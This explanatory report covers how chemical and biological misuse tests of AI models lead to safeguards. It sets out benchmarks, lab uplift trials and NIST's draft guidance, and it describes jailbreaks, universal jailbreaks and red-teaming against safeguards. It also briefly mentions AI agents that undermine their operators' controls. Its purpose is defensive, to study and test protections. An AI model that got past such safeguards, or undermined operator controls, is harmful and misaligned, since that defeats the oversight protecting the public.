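# How chemical and biological misuse evaluations determine the safeguards on foundation models

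## Capability tests, misuse safeguards and the decision that connects them

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest developers test whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They use the results to decide which protections to build around the model, how strict to make them, and who may use the model with fewer protections. This decision takes judgement because a test score measures only the model's abilities, while the danger also depends on who is using it, what other resources that person has, and what obstacles remain.

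A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, describes how developers make one in stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. In post-training, the developer shapes the model for use, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and content filters, and releases the whole system. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, and developers can add safeguards at every stage.

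The dangerous knowledge in a foundation model mostly comes with the useful knowledge, because biology and chemistry are dual-use, meaning that the same facts and skills can serve good or harmful ends. Life scientists had worked on this problem for decades before chatbots existed (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*). Understanding how pathogens work helps people develop vaccines, but it could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example from chemistry, in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and got it to make them more toxic.

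### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous domain. Developers usually run it on a version without safeguards to find out what the model would produce if those safeguards failed. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, and users can get past refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, noted in 2024 that many biosafety evaluations take place after post-training but before the developer adds mitigations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its version without safeguards "helpful-only" and in 2026 used one in a test of automated influence campaigns.

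The fullest official account of such testing is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that testers push the model's performance as high as they can, using better prompts, added software tools or further training. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should account for that difference when interpreting the results.

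NIST describes four kinds of test for chemistry and biology. Automated benchmarks are sets of hundreds or thousands of standard questions. In an assistant task, the model has to give usable guidance for a particular job, which can range from answering a short query to writing a complete multi-step protocol, and experts grade the answer against a rubric. Expert probing is less structured, with virologists, molecular biologists or biodefence specialists questioning the model at length and sometimes playing the part of an attacker. An uplift study compares what two groups of people achieve, on paper or at the laboratory bench, when one group works with the model and the other with ordinary tools such as internet search.

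Uplift is how much access to a model increases a person's chance of causing harm, compared with using only the tools they would otherwise have. If a novice would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine alone and 5% of the time with the model as well, the uplift is three percentage points, regardless of how impressive a specialist finds the model's answers.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether a model would help an attacker, but they are slow and expensive, and a fully realistic one could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. NIST suggests starting with cheaper tests and moving to costly ones if the first results are worrying or unclear. This order makes sense because a model that fails easy questions probably cannot help with the harder work of making a weapon,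 so a low score is quite informative. A high score is much less informative because, as Pannu and colleagues point out, an attacker with a competent plan still needs equipment, time and the hands-on skill that textbooks leave out.

A low score can also mislead. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a model that can operate specialised biological software may have abilities that do not show up when testers examine the two separately.

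### The main kinds of safeguard

Most of the weaknesses in the table below come from NIST's draft and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of protections against biological misuse.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | The developer removes hazardous material before training | Useful biology goes out with it, and the model may infer what is missing |
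| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests | The knowledge stays in the model; jailbreaks get past the refusals and further training can undo them |
| Classifier | A separate automated system reads requests and answers and blocks or redirects those it judges dangerous | It also stops some legitimate science, and it slows responses |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for suspicious patterns across a user's activity over time | Abuse can resemble research, and the practice intrudes on privacy |
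| Account enforcement | The developer restricts or bans users who attempt misuse | It depends on detection, and it can hit safety researchers |
| Trusted access | Vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions, under other controls | Vetting is a burden on honest users, and stolen identities can defeat it |
| Weight security | Physical and computer security stops outsiders and insiders from copying the weights | It is no help after a leak, because nobody can recall a copy |

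Any single safeguard can fail, so developers use several layers. How much an extra layer helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of two layers. If the two chances are independent, the attacker gets past both one time in a hundred. If whatever defeats the first layer also defeats the second, the chance stays at one in ten.

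Developers look for such tricks by red-teaming, paid or authorised attempts to defeat safeguards in order to measure and improve them. NIST advises giving the red team at least as much information as a real attacker would have, and making its job easier in other ways if it has less time or expertise than the attacker. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain. A weapons project involves a long series of problems, so a prompt that gets a single answer is far less useful to an attacker than one that works on most of them.

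Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and trusted access all require the developer to keep the model on computers it controls. The developer gives up that control when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Filtering the training data still has some effect on these models, though users can train them further on the material the developer left out.

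### From a test score to a safeguard

Together, the steps that NIST recommends lead from a test result to a threat model, then to a required level of protection, a choice of safeguards, and a prediction of the residual risk.

The test result shows what the model can do, while a threat model describes who might misuse it, by what route, and with what skill, time and money. NIST's examples of attackers include a lone person with little expertise, a scientist with a doctorate, and an organised violent group with funding. A developer needs a particular attacker in mind to turn a score into an estimate of uplift. The estimate must also account for barriers unrelated to AI, such as the checks that some DNA suppliers run on orders and customers.

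The required level of protection depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much risk the developer will accept. Developers often decide part of this in advance by setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes these thresholds as the point where a model may need more scrutiny, more protection or both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each define their thresholds differently.

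The developer then chooses safeguards to reach that level and predicts the residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place. NIST recommends adding a margin of safety to this estimate because attackers keep learning after release. It recommends a larger margin where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. If the residual risk is still too high, the developer can add safeguards, release the model to fewer people, or wait. The developer can present this reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level in a stated setting. NIST asks developers to document their reasoning whether or not they write a safety case, and European and Californian law now also impose transparency duties.

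The threat model matters more in this chain than its place might suggest. Suppose two developers each have a model that can answer questions about failed laboratory experiments, such as why a culture did not grow or why a measurement came out blank, as well as an expert does. The two models have identical scores.

One developer runs a free chatbot that anyone can sign up for. It plans for a lone attacker with little training and no colleague to ask. Such attackers tend to get stuck when an experiment goes wrong, so expert troubleshooting removes one of their biggest obstacles. The developer therefore puts a classifier on troubleshooting questions about dangerous organisms, monitors for repeated attempts, and lets verified scientists apply for an exemption.

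The other developer sells only to laboratories it has checked. Staff at these laboratories can already troubleshoot, so the model would add little to what a malicious employee could do alone, and a broad block would hinder nearly every customer. This developer worries instead that a well-funded outside group will steal the weights. The developer spends its money on weight security, keeps logs, and blocks only the few requests with no plausible lawful purpose.

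Both choices are reasonable. Carter Musheno helps explain why in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In Musheno's analogy, every actor starts with part of a ladder, made of money, skill, equipment and access, and AI supplies some of the missing rungs. The same help from AI may be decisive for a novice and redundant for an expert. Musheno concludes that safeguards should target the specific barrier that AI is weakening.

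This flexibility lets a developer that prefers light safeguards pick a threat model under which they are enough. To address this, NIST asks developers to document how they selected their threat profiles and why they think the list covers the relevant threats. A written threat model is useful to outsiders because evidence can show that it is wrong. For example, if trials showed that novices using the model still fail at laboratory work, the chatbot company's block would look too broad. If the laboratory supplier found its customers sharing their logins with strangers, its assumption about who uses the model would no longer hold.

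### Selection, calibration and the two errors

NIST says test results can help organisations "select and calibrate appropriate safeguards for their context". Selecting means choosing which kind of safeguard to use, while calibrating means deciding how strict it should be for different users and how many false positives (legitimate requests wrongly blocked or redirected) to accept. Two companies can both announce that they have a biology classifier but calibrate it so differently that a working virologist would barely notice one and find the other unusable.

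A custom-trained classifier typically gives each exchange a probability of being harmful, and the developer chooses the cutoff above which it steps in. In a made-up example, a service gets a million biology questions a day, ten of them dangerous. At one cutoff, the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, so it stops an average of nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones a day. A lower cutoff catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%, which stops one more dangerous question every two or three days and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones every day. To decide whether the lower cutoff is worth using, the developer has to return to its threat model and consider what the extra dangerous questions would have led to.

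A developer can therefore protect too little or block needlessly. Needless blocking is frequent and easy to see, because frustrated scientists complain. Too little protection may go unnoticed until somebody does serious harm. When chemical and biological tests give conflicting results, NIST advises developers to give more weight to the worrying result because the potential harm is so large. This argument is strongest for agents that spread from person to person, since a single failure could harm many people beyond the first victims. But caution can also harm people, because a strict filter turns away some researchers who are working on vaccines and treatments.

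Better tools can ease the conflict between blocking misuse and allowing harmless use. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than a predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Matching safeguards to the user also helps. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

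## NIST's draft guidance on matching safeguards to capabilities

Appendix D of NIST's draft, sixteen pages on chemical and biological misuse, advises developers to choose and adjust safeguards based on test results. The first draft, of July 2024, had no such appendix. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency's AI Safety Institute added it to the second draft, of January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first. Most of the method is sound, but it has a problem near the end, where a developer has to use a ranking of dangers to choose a particular level of protection.

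### Attackers, barriers and scenarios

The method starts by describing possible attackers. NIST considers lone novices, trained scientists, funded groups and states, which can call on teams of scientists and specialised facilities. For each type, a developer considers scientific experience, available time, access to materials and skill with AI models. That skill includes getting past safeguards and, for the strongest attackers, stealing the model's weights and retraining them. Describing an attacker therefore already involves judging how well safeguards will hold.

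Full threat profiles are mainly for models that may extend what malicious people can do. The developer of a weaker model can instead compare it with one already in use. NIST wants government agencies to supply suitable threat profiles and developers to contribute their knowledge of the model. It doesn't expect companies to know who is planning an attack.

An attacker faces three kinds of barriers. Technical barriers are scientific, such as the need for hands-on skill that nobody writes down, or experiments that fail for no obvious reason. Operational barriers are logistical, and include the need for premises, equipment, money and staff, as well as suppliers that screen their customers. Motivational barriers keep people from trying. The idea may never occur to them, the work may look too hard, or they may fear that investigators will trace the attack.

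A model weakens technical barriers more than operational ones, because it can explain a failed experiment far more easily than it can provide a laboratory. A benchmark of biology questions cannot measure a model's effect on motivation, so that effect is easy to overlook. A model that makes a complicated project look manageable, or spares an attacker from recruiting a colleague, could raise the risk of an attack even if its instructions add little. NIST suggests that uplift studies record changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their success.

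RAND, an American research organisation, used the same three barriers in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026). Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she had earlier worked at NIST to build up the government's capacity to evaluate models. The strategy goes further than Appendix D in matching defences to attackers. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but a well-funded group can work around these obstacles, so against such groups RAND relies more on raising the cost of an attack and the odds of getting caught.

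After identifying possible attackers and the barriers they face, the developer ranks scenarios by three factors: the harm a successful attack would cause (severity), the uplift the model would give the attacker (counterfactual effect), and the likelihood that the model will have abilities that remove a particular barrier within the period under assessment.

NIST gives no rule for combining severity, likelihood and counterfactual effect, and only suggests that developers document the weights they use. The method of combining them can change which threat ranks higher. Suppose a developer scores each factor from 1 to 5. A state programme working with a contagious agent gets 5 for severity, 4 for likelihood, and 1 for counterfactual effect because its scientists hardly need help. A novice working with a less dangerous agent gets 3 on every factor. Adding the scores puts the state programme first,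 by 10 to 9, while multiplying them puts the novice first, by 27 to 20. Multiplying makes more sense, since severity should count for little where the model adds little, but a developer that added the scores would still be following the draft.

### How close a test comes to the real danger

What a test result means depends on how the test task relates to the misuse it stands for. NIST distinguishes five relations.

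| Relation to the misuse task | Example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the attacker's own task | The most direct evidence, but often too dangerous to collect |
| Safe proxy | Work on a harmless organism that demands the same skills | Comparable evidence, if the skills really are the same |
| Critical subtask | One difficult step in a longer process | Failure suggests that the whole process is out of reach |
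| Similar capabilities | Ordinary research help in a working laboratory | A rough guide, with room for large errors |
| Simpler task | General science questions | Failure is reassuring, while success settles little |

In January 2025, NIST noted that leading models often matched human experts on simpler tasks. These tasks had already lost much of their value by then, because a test that every leading model passes cannot show that any of them is safe.

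Running a close-match test could itself cause harm. For work on dangerous agents, the draft says only that organisations typically find safe proxies more valuable. Commenting on the second draft in *NIST AI 800-1 2PD*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted NIST to recommend outright against close-match tests on pathogens, warning of accidents and of leaving behind instructions that someone else could misuse.

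A developer that cannot afford laboratory studies can use proxy model comparison, measuring its model against a widely used one whose risks are better understood. The draft's example is odd because its reference model, Model A, gave people substantial uplift in laboratory studies. Model B scores much lower than A on troubleshooting questions, and NIST suggests that B's developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. But the lower score shows only that B is weaker than a model known to help, and B might still help a great deal. The comparison would be much more reassuring if the studies had found that A gave no worrying uplift.

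### Use profiles and access tiers

To connect capabilities with safeguards, NIST sorts seven task categories into three use profiles, according to the balance between legitimate use and potential harm. It gives an example of suitable access for each profile.

| Use profile | Task categories | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use: many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Integrating scientific knowledge, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments | Basic identity check and monitoring |
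| High-impact dual-use: significant legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Laboratory assistance; laboratory automation; acquiring or making agents; designing agents and testing them by computer | The same, plus proof of institutional affiliation and closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful: very few legitimate uses | Weaponisation and dissemination; getting round biosecurity controls | Highly restricted access, strong security and continuous monitoring |

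Each profile describes a kind of task, regardless of how well a model performs it, so a model that gives mediocre laboratory help falls in the same category as one that gives excellent help. The profiles also don't distinguish between organisms, so help with a failed yeast culture is grouped with help with a dangerous pathogen. Taken literally, the lightest tier would also have a chatbot check a student's identity before helping with a literature review, although NIST says only that such tasks "may merit" a check. NIST acknowledges that developers might do better to map capabilities onto the stages of a possible attack.

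### Laboratory assistance from test result to safeguard

The laboratory assistance category covers step-by-step instructions, help with setting up a laboratory, guidance on specialised software, and troubleshooting, including from images. Such help can make honest research more accurate, but it can also reduce the expertise that dangerous work requires.

Under NIST's approach, a developer whose model matches specialists on a written troubleshooting benchmark should run better tests. Experts first grade the model's answers to open-ended laboratory problems. If the results are still worrying, the developer runs an uplift study in which novices attempt a harmless proxy task in a laboratory. The study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and enough time for repeated attempts, because people often improve markedly after failing once. Analysts should also examine the best performers,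 since a few very successful novices could be dangerous even if average performance barely improves.

If novices with the model succeed noticeably more often than those without it, the developer has learned that the model weakens a technical barrier for people with little training. This doesn't show that the model would get them premises or materials, so the scenario to plan for is a novice who already has both or can obtain them.

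Laboratory assistance is high-impact dual-use, so the suggested tier includes checks on identity and affiliation, with closer monitoring. The developer might give full help to scientists who pass these checks, and give everyone else a version that answers ordinary laboratory questions but refuses to troubleshoot work on dangerous agents. The developer decides where to draw the line between ordinary and dangerous questions. It would also have good reason to work with suppliers, because getting materials is now one of the main remaining obstacles. The profile and its suggested tier would have been the same even if the novices had gained nothing from the model.

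### Four approaches and their limits

Appendix D highlights four approaches to protection. NIST is most open about the limits of changing a model's training. It warns that filtering the training data can remove useful biology, that the model may infer what was left out, and that someone who steals the weights can train the model on the missing material.

Detecting and blocking requests matters most for predominantly harmful tasks, because blocking these obstructs few honest users. The blocks also have to withstand jailbreaks, and NIST describes current safeguards elsewhere in the draft as often brittle.

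The appendix gives no specific drawbacks for the other two approaches, tiered access and cooperation with suppliers. These suppliers could include DNA manufacturers, pathogen collections and cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers. One proposal is to attach a cryptographically signed certificate to a DNA design that records where the design came from and what the user intended.

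The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of July 2025 covers some drawbacks missing from NIST's draft. For example, it notes that no law then required DNA suppliers to screen orders, so not all of them did. The Forum sorts safeguards by function into five groups: limiting capability, shaping behaviour, detecting and intervening, controlling access, and supporting defences elsewhere in society. This splits NIST's training approach, putting data filtering in the first group and refusal training in the second. Unlearning, another way to limit capability, is meant to remove particular knowledge after training, but attackers may be able to restore it with modest effort.

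The Forum also marks how established each technique is. Only refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers appeared in the safety frameworks of all its member companies. It marked identity verification and credential-based access as experimental or only proposed. All three of NIST's access tiers use measures of this kind, so the draft relied heavily on techniques that the industry had barely established in 2025.

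Sources also disagree about refusals. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outright refusal may push attackers to vary their methods, making misuse harder to detect, so monitoring might sometimes replace refusal instead of supporting it. The Forum recommends no particular combination of safeguards, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks.

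### Predictions and the record behind them

NIST's most useful suggestion in the appendix is that developers make evidence-based predictions about how well safeguards will work against each type of attacker, and document how these predictions inform their decisions. Evidence can disprove such predictions, just as it can disprove a written threat model.

Predictions have to differ by attacker because the same safeguard may stop a novice but only delay a funded group. NIST thinks basic restrictions on an online service, combined with user verification, can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated people. It also says a developer may not need the strictest security for model weights unless its threat assessment includes capable, well-resourced attackers. This is reasonable as long as novices have to work out how to bypass the safeguards themselves. Once somebody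 publishes a working jailbreak, novices can copy it, so NIST also advises developers to consider what may become public.

There is no template for the record, but the documentation lists in the main text contain enough to build one. The entries below are invented and continue the laboratory assistance example.

| Attacker | Prediction | Evidence | Decision | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
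| Lone novice | At most 5% get sustained dangerous help in 40 hours | None of 60 novice red-teamers succeeded in that time | Open general access with the classifier on | A jailbreak that novices can copy |
| Trained scientist | The model adds little to existing skill | Trained biologists gained little in an uplift study | Offer fuller access after checks on identity and employer | A later study that finds large gains |
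| Funded group | The classifier delays the group without stopping it, and theft of the weights is the larger danger | Specialists tested the company's network for weaknesses | Strengthen weight security before release | An intrusion, or a failed security test |

A good record would also give the uncertainty behind the first prediction. If the true success rate were 5%, there would still be nearly a one-in-twenty chance that all 60 testers would fail. Sixty failures therefore support only the claim that the rate is at most about 5%. To support a claim of 1% by the same standard, about 300 testers would all have to fail.

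The full file would include the reasons for the choice of attackers, the models used for comparison, and the red team's expertise, time and level of access. It would also include what the company will do if later measurements show that the safeguards are inadequate. NIST also recommends comparing past risk assessments with what happened, where that information is available, which would show whether a developer's predictions are reliable.

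The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security commented that this scheme has a large gap, because it leaves unclear how developers will know that a given safeguard reduces risk. It proposed adding groups to uplift studies, with each group using a version of the model that has a different level of protection. For example, if 10% of participants succeed without the model, 30% with an unprotected version and 14% with a protected one, the safeguards have removed 16 of the 20 percentage points of uplift. But these studies use harmless stand-in tasks, which a classifier aimed at dangerous agents would let through, so researchers would have to adjust the classifier to treat the stand-ins as dangerous.

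Outsiders may see little of such a record. NIST suggests that developers might publish their methods, ranking factors and general categories of attacker, but advises care with detailed scenarios and the risk estimates for them. This caution is sensible for security, though it means the public could check the method but not the predictions.

In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, wanted developers to consult independent experts, including social scientists, with protections for sensitive information. It also asked NIST to explain the purpose of each recommended document, because vague documents are often of little use to the people they are meant for.

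CDT's position on privacy is harder to reconcile with the access tiers. CDT favours monitoring that shows developers only anonymous, aggregated information about what users ask. This could reveal a rise in suspicious questions, but the closer monitoring suggested for high-impact tasks may require a company to follow one verified person's activity over time.

### Thresholds and conflicting results

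NIST does not specify a benchmark score, an amount of uplift or a level of residual risk at which a safeguard becomes necessary or sufficient. It asks developers to combine safeguards until their own organisation finds the risk acceptable. Developers could therefore set very different classifier cutoffs and all comply with the draft. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to add more detail, for example by linking mitigations to levels of risk or harm.

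Before Appendix D existed, RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles and risk thresholds than the first draft gave. The second draft contains much fuller profiles but still no numerical thresholds.

Jonas Schuett, Sophie Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, also commented on the first draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models: Comments on the Initial Public Draft*. They argued that risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They preferred capability thresholds, which developers can assess more reliably, and would use estimates of acceptable risk mainly to help set those thresholds. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to write a safety case before release. The second draft still ties the release decision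 to assessed risk and the organisation's own risk tolerance.

Leaving out numbers is defensible. Chemical and biological attacks are rare, so there is little history from which to estimate a baseline, and a national threshold might have given a false impression of precision. But NIST could have urged each developer to set its own threshold before seeing the scores. The draft does recommend planning safeguards in advance and recording the criteria for them, yet a company could write criteria so loose that no result would trigger a change.

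The draft's second gap is in how it handles conflicting results. Suppose a model reaches expert level on a benchmark, but novices who use it in the lab do no better than those without it. NIST advises favouring the worrying result, which would mean stronger safeguards. But NIST also says that a cheap test may raise a concern that more rigorous testing does not bear out, and that uplift studies generally give more reliable evidence than expert assessment. If the worrying result always takes precedence, there is little point in paying for a more reliable study after a cheap test has raised a concern.

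A workable rule would be to act on the cheaper test's result until a better study is complete, then relax safeguards only if that study was large and realistic enough to have detected a dangerous effect. The draft contains no such rule. Trials with novices have begun to show how well the different tests predict real assistance.

### Status in late 2026

The guidance appears to have remained a draft. NIST's page for the updated guidelines describes a comment period that ended on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the close of that consultation as the latest event. There is no sign of a final version or a third draft. The guidance is voluntary in any case, so a developer's legal duties come from elsewhere.

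NIST has since worked more on measurement. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a separate draft about running benchmarks. In May, NIST (2026) announced it was restarting a task group on chemical and biological security within its AI consortium, whose work it expected to resume in earnest in August. The group's stated purpose is to share approaches to measurement and evaluation. In October, NIST and two security agencies issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. But according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these deal with AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls.

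## Trials and benchmarks as predictors of real assistance

NIST's draft doesn't resolve the conflict that arises when a model matches experts on a benchmark but doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Two studies published in February 2026 produced results that conflict in a similar way. In one, chatbots more than tripled the accuracy of people with little background in biology on hard problems at a computer. In the other, similar people spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and those with chatbots finished the main tasks no more often than those without. Both studies used models from around mid-2025. A developer deciding whether its model needs stronger safeguards has to work out how much weight to give each result.

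### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without large language models (LLMs), the kind of foundation model behind chatbots. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and most did a single long coding task under one condition. Participants working without LLMs could search the web but had to avoid AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Those working with them could use several leading models and check one against another, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

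Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate is based on a ratio of odds, which compare successes with failures. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) is 2.63 to 6.87. The effect was large but varied a lot between tasks.

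| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | No data |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | No data |

In the long virology task, all participants received the scientific paper the task came from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for information, where models would have helped most. The explanation is plausible, but this task is weak evidence for it because the organisers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

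Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Uplift could therefore grow as people get better at using chatbots, even if the models stay the same.

The study also found that about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The finding rests on the absence of complaints from participants, and many of the questions were ordinary science that a well-calibrated safeguard should let through.

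### Novices at the bench

The laboratory study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had 153 participants, compared with eight and ten in two earlier laboratory trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The nonprofit Active Site ran the larger study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

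Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had safety training, four hours of teaching on how to use chatbots, and 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to choose. The models ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used models.

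The five tasks were harmless but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Models seemed to help with smaller steps, but they did not raise the number of people who finished. People with models succeeded at growing cells more often than those without (69% against 55%) and about six days sooner. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

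### What the null result rules out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the much lower rate they saw without models, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

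But the trial is strong evidence against the completion rate that forecasters expected with models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. If the true rate with models had been 27%, it would have been extremely unlikely for as few as four of the 77 participants with models to finish. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%.

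In the trial, mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of untrained people into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but they may have doubled a small chance of success. A developer could reasonably cite the trial against claims of dramatic uplift, but not as proof that its model adds nothing.

Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it fits the pattern of small gains at many steps.

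### Why computer and laboratory results diverge

One review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. There is good reason to expect this, because growing cells requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful resource.

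Benchmarks also don't test how well people use a model. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* on a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a method for joining them. That choice requires only analysis at a computer, so a good model should be able to make it.

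The original paper counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and a workable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

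The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis changes what the trial implies for safeguards. A better model would change little if poor lab technique were the main obstacle, but it could make a large difference if much of the problem was bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

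### How quickly a trial goes out of date

By December 2026, the models that participants started with were about a year and a half old. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that four new frontier models had launched while it ran. Time was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial's $1.9 million cost was comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks, but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that Active Site expected to publish a follow-up trial later that year, but that models would probably have improved again by then.

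METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which developers can run on every new model. Between trials, developers would rely on the benchmarks. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

An old trial is still useful as a baseline. Before this trial, experts disagreed widely about what share of novices could do the work unaided, and the median guess among virologists was 30%. If a later trial finds that 7% succeed without models and 25% with them, it will be much clearer that the models caused the increase.

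### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the benchmark that appears most often in these arguments. It has roughly 300 questions (published counts differ), many with images, about laboratory methods and failed experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

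The scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would succeed one time in 32. Leading virologists averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, and in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of them. By May 2026 the newest models scored between 55% and 61%, which according to Hindustan Times put them level with teams of top virologists. Scores from different reports may not be comparable. Beam's result, for example, covers only the 107 questions without images.

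While models scored below experts on the VCT, developers could cite it as evidence that stronger safeguards weren't yet necessary. The makers of leading models can no longer make that argument. They need either a better test showing that novices can't use the models' advice, or safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse if novices can. The better test takes months, so the safeguards usually have to come first.

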